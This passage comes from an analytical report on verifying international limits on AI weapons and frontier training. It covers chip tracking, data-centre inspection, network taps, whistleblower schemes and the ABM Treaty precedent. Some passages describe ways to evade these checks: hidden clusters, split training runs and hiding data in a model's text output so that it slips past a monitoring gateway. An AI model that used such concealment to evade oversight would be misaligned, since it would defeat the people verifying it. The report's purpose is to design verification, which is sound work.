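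Doctrine can be more directly relevant. According to 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian retelling of a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The revised text apparently states that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select and strike targets automatically. Both statements can be true, since "may require" is the kind of hedge most general staffs use to keep an option open without choosing it.

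A budget request can give a misleading picture of the programme it funds. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. An increase to about 240 times the earlier figure could reasonably alarm an analyst in Beijing. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidated all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase was probably existing work under a new heading. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the comptroller, at the budget briefing, described the money as covering drone platforms and "contested logistics" as well as autonomy.

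Most of the request also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June the senator who chairs the defence appropriations subcommittee called a new reconciliation bill with defence money "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The regular spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved gave the group $1 billion, which is less than a fiftieth of the request but more than four times the previous year's money (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). A rival would have been badly misled by either taking the request at face value or dismissing it.

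Smith reports that in that episode Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed. This remark is more revealing than the headline figure, because an official who names something he would sacrifice gives better evidence of his priorities than one who asks for more of everything. But Michael was also arguing for the money, so the remark is partly advocacy.

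Hegseth announced a new organisation to watch, an Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo in which its planners set deadlines two months later. They want guidance to the services on robotics careers issued by 4 December, a commander nominated by 7 January and the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if legislation does not come.

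Recruitment gives a slower signal. The US Navy plans to double its qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal 2029, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Engineers take years to hire and train, so the plan is harder to fake than a speech, but a navy also needs them for maintenance schedules and payroll.

Audits are useful because auditors have no stake in promoting the programme. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors surveyed Pentagon projects that included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, and officials admitted that projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. Few of the states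 that a treaty would need to cover publish similar audits.

### Chinese procurement notices

China's military publishes some evidence because it needs suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched military procurement notices for Chinese keywords. They then used a second keyword test and a language model separately to check whether each notice concerned AI, and a person decided the cases where the results differed.

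| What McFaul and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations that bid | 3,789 |
| Organisations that won at least one contract | 1,560 |
| Organisations that won two or more, with subsidiaries counted under their parents | 338 |
| Notices that gave a price | 2,090 |
| Total of those prices | $535.5 million |

The average stated price is about $256,000, enough for an experiment or some software but far too little for a fleet of drones. Almost three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, so anyone monitoring only the big state arms makers would miss most of the suppliers. The definition of "AI-related" was broad and included data labelling and hardware that might carry AI. The May-to-December count of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, but McFaul and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the trend, partly because some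 notices from early 2023 are missing.

A request for proposals shows more of what the buyer wants than a contract award does, though an award shows that somebody has agreed to pay. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 such requests from the same two years, reading a large subset by hand. They concentrated on command, sensing and targeting. Many buyers wanted delivery within three to six months. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. A single operator could hardly consider 80 separate strikes, so the request is weak evidence of a drone that attacks without approval. The evidence is weak because the aircraft might carry only cameras, or several operators might share the work.

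These notices are more credible than speeches, because a leader who boasts about military AI may be bluffing. A procurement officer who wants bids from unfamiliar companies has to describe the product in enough detail for them to build it. Probasco and colleagues suspect this is why a usually secretive military was so specific.

Public tenders are also easy to misread. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon system among the 9,000. China does buy major weapons, so it must buy them through other channels, and the absence of autonomous drones from public tenders would be very weak evidence that it was not buying them. The researchers also could not tell whether the army adopted anything it asked for. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so the work is hard for others to check. When Reuters reviewed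 Chinese military tenders, it likewise could not verify all those that another research group had seen.

### Scher's catalogue

Research may not require a purchase order. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines how governments could verify limits on research, though his concern is superintelligence rather than weapons. The limits would be part of an international agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be developed safely. He does not specify which research the agreement should ban.

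He considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret project, possibly with secret data centres. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that inspectors know about and that generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps acting from conviction, who would probably progress slowly unless they found a wholly new approach. The state is the greatest threat to the weapon rule, since rogue academics do not equip military units.

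Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms in four groups. The last column below applies them to the weapon rule, which he does not discuss.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Use for the weapon rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Good: they work on any secret that people share |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registered research plans, record-keeping | Partial: they could apply to drone makers, who would resist on grounds of secrecy |
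| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Slight: drone software needs few chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the spread of models that can do AI research | Slight: software that recognises people is already widespread |

He says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is a public instruction from leaders that taking part in a secret project, even under orders, is a serious offence.

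His most important evidence comes from a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, who estimated the compute used to develop the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent. Measured as total computing work, the threshold was about 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in the training rule. Eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would do that much work in under four days.

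This finding both supports and weakens the case for early verification. Inspectors who watched only enormous training runs would miss the work that produced half of these ideas. But Scher calls eight-chip clusters "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every one in the world. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the state of the art eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

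### Whistleblowers, interviews and registered plans

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower has to know about the project and that it is illegal, so Scher would have governments brief researchers on the rules and on how to report a breach. Employees could then contact the verification body through a secure channel, anonymously if necessary. Scher suggests asylum for the employee's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body would collect no penalties, so its members would have to fund the rewards. Inspectors would still need corroboration before accusing anybody, since an informant may be mistaken or working for a rival.

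Defectors have exposed weapons programmes before, and large programmes are more vulnerable to them. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 5 per cent for a team of five, 33 per cent for forty engineers and 98 per cent for four hundred. Real insiders do not decide independently, since a government that imprisons leakers frightens all of them at once. The last stage in breaking the weapon rule has the fewest witnesses, because three or four programmers could write the update that removes the approval step.

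Interviews reach people who would never come forward on their own. Inspectors would first list everyone able to do the forbidden work. For frontier AI, Scher estimates that this is plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people. Inspectors would ask each person about restricted research since the rule took effect, and could then check the answers against those of colleagues and laboratory records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspector, but the researcher may have more reason to fear the government official than the inspector.

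He would add lie detectors as an extra layer, though he acknowledges that nobody has shown they work for screening. Even with a fairly good one, most alarms would be false. If ten of 10,000 researchers are violators, and a test flags 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of everyone else, it flags eight violators and 999 innocent people.

Pre-registration asks laboratories to report before they start. It could work like this:

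1. A declared laboratory describes a planned experiment, including its purpose and method.
2. The verification body screens the plan, largely with software, and clears, questions or refuses it.
3. The laboratory runs the experiment and keeps its code and computing logs.
4. Inspectors request some of those records and compare them with the plan.

Scher's proposal covers the first two steps, and the others follow from his separate proposal for record-keeping. Universities and drug companies already submit experiments on people for approval, though the process is slower than he has in mind. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental breaches. It would also remove an excuse, because a laboratory caught doing banned research must have bypassed the register, a flagrant violation, unless the screeners had made a mistake. The weak point is that nobody can reliably predict where research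 will lead. An honest plan to recognise people in thermal images for mountain rescue could still give an army most of what it needs.

All three methods also need a rule that applies at this early stage. Under the current weapon rule, an engineer who reported research or trials would not be reporting a violation. Negotiators would have to ban development as well, or at least require states to declare it.

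### Bluff, silence and surveillance

Governments write strategies for an audience. A weak state may announce autonomous swarms that it cannot build in order to deter a neighbour, and an office that wants a bigger budget will describe its work as revolutionary. Telling a bluff from a plan requires a model of the rival, which brings its own problems. If inspectors treat published aims as grounds for suspicion, they also discourage governments from publishing, because the government that publishes most attracts the most inspections.

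The absence of public documents revealing a forbidden programme is almost no evidence that a state doesn't have one. If only one in fifty states with a forbidden drone programme would reveal it in a public document, and no innocent state would publish such a document, then finding none lowers the estimated probability of a programme from 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent.

The most serious objection is that research restrictions could harm researchers. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards his mechanisms could enable political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The mechanisms include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, offices where phones are banned, and sting operations. Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military has already asked for tools to score people by the risky websites they register on and to flag the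 use of VPNs, which hide a person's browsing. A treaty that required such monitoring would give it international approval. Scher notes that whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk, which is a good reason to begin with them.

Monitoring researchers is easier to justify for superintelligence, if Scher is right that it could lead to human extinction, than for a drone. The weapon rule concerns a serious but limited danger, and much of the research behind such a drone also serves rescue teams and carmakers. It is hard to justify monitoring all those researchers when inspectors could examine the drone makers instead.

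### Declarations as a baseline

A declaration can be useful even if nobody believes it, which gives supporters of early verification a good reply on bluff and silence. If a state declares 20,000 drones, each needing an operator's approval, inspectors can estimate roughly how many control stations and trained operators it will need. If they later find only a tenth as many, they can ask about the discrepancy, whatever the state intended by its declaration. The American deadlines are useful in a similar way, because anyone can check whether the new command has a nominee by 7 January and whether its forces in October 2027 resemble the plan.

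A duty to declare every programme for weapons that recognise people would also make an undeclared programme a breach in itself, whereas today a government can say nothing about a drone programme without breaking any rule. Inspectors could establish the breach years before the drone entered service, without having to prove what anyone meant to do with it.

The declaration must be written and precise enough for evidence to contradict it. The Shenzhen understanding on human control is neither written nor that precise. Even a precise declaration would not help inspectors find an undeclared project that needs only eight chips. Finding that kind of research would still depend on informants and intelligence services.

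## The case for inspecting chips, data centres and training runs

The argument for inspecting large-scale computing is that thirty thousand chips are much harder to hide than eight. Code and data fit on a hard drive and engineers can travel, but a big training run needs a building, a great deal of electricity and hardware that very few companies can make.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record every new AI chip before it reached a customer. In the worst case, governments could halt production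 at the same factories.

Large data centres also take long enough to build that satellites have hundreds of chances to photograph the work before a model trained there is in any weapon. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas needs around two years of construction, a few thousand building workers and $32 billion, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

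### The size of a forbidden run

The earlier estimate of a little over three months for 30,000 chips assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an H100. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The host can spread those chip-days over many chips or few.

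| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100–150 MW |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 30–45 MW |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 10–15 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1–1.5 MW |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1–0.15 MW |

The lower power figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who allow about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. The higher ones follow *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, including servers and network switches. For 30,000 chips, 40 MW is a reasonable middle figure.

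A smaller cluster is easier to hide, but its owner has to hide it for longer. With fewer than a few thousand chips, a run covered by the training rule takes so many years that the rule is hardly worth breaking, which is why it suits inspectors so well. Its main limitation is that a model that recognises targets might need only 10^20 operations, which one chip can perform in about three days.

### Checking a declared site

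Inspectors would begin by counting the chips in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors do this and set up cameras to make sure that no chips leave. This requires access to the site but no new technology. The host might still hide extra chips, and Baker says these could be among the declared racks, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, or in secret rooms. The host could also move chips during the visit to an area that had already been inspected, so inspectors would need to control the doors while they count.

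A chip could also confirm its own location, which engineers call attestation. Servers in known places would send the chip a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem to be that a host could extract this key and have another machine answer in the chip's place. They expect the method to require either new chips or a second processor beside each existing one.

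Inspectors who know where the chips are still cannot tell what they computed, and a finished training run leaves no material to weigh. The host should therefore have to commit to its records while the work is under way, by giving inspectors a hash of each log. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash, but changing the file changes the hash, so the host cannot later rewrite a log without inspectors noticing.

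Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a full procedure based on this idea, in a working draft from Scher's institute:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes everything that enters or leaves a group of chips.
2. The host and the inspectors both receive the hashes. The host keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part of it was.
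3. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the host loads the matching data into a small, isolated computer room inside its own building.
4. At least three sets of computers in that room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the computation again.
5. The room releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

A host fails the test if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. If the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or something may have malfunctioned.

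Logs can be accurate and still leave work out. Power sensors can help detect the missing work, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. Suppose the meters show 30,000 chips working hard for 96 days, but the verified logs cover only 60 of those days. The other 36 days amount to about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

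Scher and Thiergart also describe a cheaper approach, which is to make large training runs impractical on the inspected chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions only need to send out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their connection to everything else. Those chips could still serve customers, but they could not usefully join 30,000 others in training a model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors to make sure nobody adds a cable.

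### How many records to check

Inspectors can't rerun everything a data centre does, but they do not have to. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of records are false, inspectors who sample 300 have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, that chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors need to sample about 3,000 records to bring it back to 95 per cent.

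Cankaya points out that the sample needed to detect a given percentage does not grow with the amount of computing under inspection. But the training rule forbids a fixed amount of work, which becomes a smaller percentage as the industry grows. The table assumes that every chip runs all year at the speed used above and that every record covers the same amount of work.

| Chips under inspection | One forbidden run as a share of a year's work | Samples for 95% detection |
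|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 26% | 10 |
| 800,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 20.2 million | 0.04% | 7,600 |

The last row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for all the frontier AI chips in the world. Even for that many chips, 7,600 checks a year is a small job for a treaty body, so the number of samples is not the obstacle.

The chance of detecting false records depends on the quality of each check. If 1 per cent of records are false, an inspector who samples 300 has a 95 per cent chance of detection with a check that recognises every false record. The chance falls to 78 per cent if the check recognises only half of them. Honest errors also cause false alarms. If one record in a thousand fails because of a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, an inspector who takes 300 samples a week will get about fifteen a year. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement,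 while letting the host blame every mismatch on a fault would weaken deterrence. The draft calls for testing to learn which faults are normal, and for an agreed series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or cheating, though nobody has yet written those steps.

### What engineers have built so far

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, is the broadest survey of these methods. It draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers rules on using thousands of AI chips for months at a time and describes six "layers", each of which could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

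| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Distrust of the chip's suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
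| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work adds up to the expected total | Needs trusted computers for analysis, and better estimates of the power a job should draw |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
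| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Six layers are valuable because a host would have to defeat all of them at once. But only the last three, which rely on people, are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research and development, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without those mechanisms.

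The designs published in 2026 are more specific. Cankaya's avoids the problem of distrusted chips because the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. They share only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which both can examine under a microscope. Several of the other components already have civilian uses. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. But nobody has assembled the whole system or let a skilled team try to break it.

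The design also suits some rules better than others. A model can answer a user's question within a few hundred chips, with modest traffic across the boundary. A training run may occupy an entire cluster, so inspectors would have to put the boundary around all of it or tap the much busier internal cables, and engineers are still working out whether they can do that cheaply. Inspectors checking a rule on training would depend on this less-developed part of the design.

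Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the isolated computer room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave the claimed result, and reveals nothing else about the data or the model. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (the fragments of text that such models process). At that rate, one chip could prove 300 samples in less than three days. But the best current models are far larger, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding errors inside such a proof is still an unsolved problem.

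*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a second design. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre would pass through a gateway that hashes the contents, overwrites unused fields that could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a hidden message either. The design builds on several earlier proposals, including a 2025 Oxford report in which Ben Harack and others suggested "digital perimeters" that commit a cluster's operator to a record of its traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals shows that Harack's group combined technical checks with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and visits to chip factories.

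The gateway exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The largest acknowledged gap is that a dishonest host could hide messages in a language model's output, using the partly random choice of words to encode them. Inspectors cannot rule this out by rerunning the model, because of small rounding differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about a tenth of a bit per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing text at full speed would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close the gap, and recent work suggests that this is feasible. The gateway makes a secretly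 trained model hard to remove from the building, but it does not stop a host from training one.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All of these checks apply to chips that inspectors already know about, but a state planning to break the training rule would more likely use chips it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared chips to be the first part of verification to fail as violations come to need less computing. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones hold up better because inspectors start with chips they know about.

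Inspectors could first compare the number of chips manufactured with the number whose owners they can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how many chips can be traced from public information. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain up to roughly a million chips, and a million H100s could complete the forbidden run in three days. Chip accounting would need to be about thirty times more precise to rule out a hidden cluster of 30,000.

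Knowing who owns chips does not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of them. Epoch AI measures its coverage by computing capacity and estimates it at 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78. Even when a building has been well studied, its users can remain unknown. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that it may not know who is renting the chips in a data centre or how much they use.

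Satellite images work best on large sites, where cooling equipment is easy to see because nearly all the electricity that chips consume becomes heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants usually found at much larger buildings, and that mismatch is a good indicator. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit. The researcher Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres from above. It found every site in his sample with more than 10 MW of power and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

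Electricity records can also help inspectors find large data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to examine each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses use that much power too, so the smaller data centres are harder to identify this way. Baker says purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centres can provide further leads.

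These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if someone is, nobody can rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips with full confidence, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The forbidden run needs a cluster in this range.

Teague and colleagues examined in detail whether chips could be hidden on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from 100,000 chips in sealed pods 35 metres down, because currents would disperse it. Building the site would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Keeping the chips running would be harder still. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the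 same rate, a forbidden run on 30,000 chips would suffer about 1,400 interruptions, many of them needing a technician to replug or clean a cable. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheat to prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a cluster could stay hidden, but not for how long. A simple model shows why duration matters. Suppose a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, a figure invented for illustration. A state that builds a new site over two years and then trains for three months has a 25 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout. If it can fit out an old factory in six months instead, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Using 10,000 chips in that factory rather than 30,000 stretches the training to nine and a half months, so the smaller cluster helps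 the violator only if it cuts the monthly risk below about 3 per cent. Anything that shortens preparation, such as a stock of chips bought before the treaty, helps the violator more than a clever disguise would.

Successfully tracking new chips would gradually make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chip can escape registration, inspectors only have to find those already hidden when the agreement began.

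### Training as a control point since 2023

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre judged training the best point at which to control AI. Part of their reasoning still holds, because chip production remains concentrated and a government still can't recall a released model. But several developments have weakened the claim.

One is distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Six such sites would supply the 30,000 chips in the example above, and each would draw only 5 to 7.5 MW, below the level at which Clymer's software was reliable. Slower connections between sites would lengthen the run, but by how much depends on methods that are still improving. The possibility of splitting a run is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

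Better algorithms weaken the training rule even if nobody breaks it. If an equally capable model needed only a tenth of the computing, 3,000 chips could train it in 96 days on about 4 MW. Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters, which are the hardest to detect.

The largest legitimate training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, on existing trends, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in little more than a day. As the biggest sites grow, they become easier to see, but a forbidden run inside one takes up a smaller share of its computing.

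Developers also improve models after the main training run, and Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover this later training and the everyday use of models. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and others, one of those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, already sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training, a tenth of its limit for the main run. Checking such limits takes inspectors further into a company's ordinary work than checks at Lamberth and Scharre's control point would.

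### What chip inspections can do for the weapon rule

This approach almost completely fails to verify the weapon rule. A training run of 10^20 operations is a millionth of the size that the training rule forbids, and a hundredth of the size at which monitoring would begin under Scher's draft agreement, the strictest of the eight proposals. That draft also requires monitoring of any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. An army could train its target-recognition model on one chip over a long weekend and stay far below both thresholds.

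Lowering the limit to 10^20 would not make the method work. Each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips could then exceed the limit every three days, so inspectors would have to monitor every university laboratory and hospital that owned one. They would find many legitimate image-recognition projects and could not tell most of them from the army's using computing records.

An army that adapted a published model, or bought a commercial one, would need even less computing. Inspectors could verify the training rule perfectly without learning whether the drones wait for approval. A state with forbidden drones is about as likely to pass a data-centre inspection as a state without them, so passing is almost no evidence that a state doesn't have them.

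Data-centre inspections could help in one case, when the software that chooses targets runs in a data centre and sends its orders by radio. Its traffic would then pass through a network tap, and Cankaya's system is meant to check what a model is used for as well as how it was trained. An army would have to accept this equipment in its own command centres, which is a lot to ask. The equipment would also miss the hypothetical drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its radio link, because that drone has to carry its software on board.

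## The case for inspecting prototypes and weapon trials

The software on the hypothetical jam-resistant drone may never pass through a monitored data centre, but the army still has to test it by flying the drone, usually at a range with instruments and closed airspace. Inspectors there could learn far more about the drone's purpose than from a budget line or a chip count. If it dives on a dummy soldier while its radio link is jammed, the army would struggle to claim that it was built for mountain rescue. The brigades do not have the drone yet, so a rival that objects can still hope to stop it, though this would be harder than during preparation.

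Experts from rival countries agree on the need for realistic trials. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by CNAS, a Washington research organisation, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The experts want armies to test AI weapons in conditions as close as possible to real use, and to check that fail-safe modes work. They did not speak for their governments, but a careful army would want such trials for its own benefit.

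The army would also need many test flights. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone finds its target at least 90 per cent of the time, it needs 29 successes in a row, because a drone that only just reached 90 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.9^29). Showing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If a rival's satellites and listening posts have a 1 per cent chance of detecting any one flight, independently of the others, they have a 25 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 29 flights and a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 299.

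Waiting until weapon trials are over makes an agreement harder to reach. The United States tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads around 1970. After that, it could not realistically expect to bar Soviet tests of similar missiles, and the Soviet Union built them too.

### Where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty drew the line

The main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The word "develop" is vague and could arguably cover even an engineer's sketch of a space laser. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the ban on development began with field testing of a prototype or a "breadboard model", meaning a rough working version.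 According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries did not restrict laboratory work because neither could verify the other's.

Named test sites made this line easier to monitor. Both countries could still test fixed land-based defences, and the Department of State (1972) listed the ranges for them: White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and a range near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union. Each country could have at most 15 launchers at its ranges and needed the other's agreement to use a new range. Both also promised not to deliberately hide anything from the other's national technical means.

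The treaty also had to stop either country from gradually turning an ordinary air-defence missile into a missile defence, so it banned testing other weapons "in an ABM mode". According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries agreed in 1978 that an interceptor had been tested in that mode if it had tried to intercept a strategic missile, or part of one, in flight. This definition depends on what the weapon did in the test, so nobody has to open it up. A similar rule would suit drones, since a lawful drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. Negotiators could treat every drone of a given type as an autonomous weapon once one of them had attacked a dummy target without approval.

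The ABM Treaty allowed "adjuncts", devices that helped an interceptor, launcher or radar but could not replace it, and limited devices that could serve as substitutes. Software that highlights possible targets for an operator is similar to an adjunct, but if it could do the operator's job alone, it would be a substitute. An army could switch many drones between these roles by changing a setting, so a trial would show only the role it had chosen for that trial.

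### The broad and narrow readings

In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defences using new technology such as lasers. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was then researching such weapons. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) shows that supporters and opponents of this reading agreed that the treaty allowed laboratory research and prohibited deployment of the new devices. They disagreed about the stage in between, when a state might test a laser in orbit.

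Part of the argument was about a comma in the treaty's definition of a missile defence: a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the broad reading took the list as part of the definition, which would leave lasers outside most of the treaty. Harbour replies that a phrase like this, after a comma, only adds information. She compares it with a sentence in which Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts. Without the comma, the last phrase would describe the pies instead of Tom.

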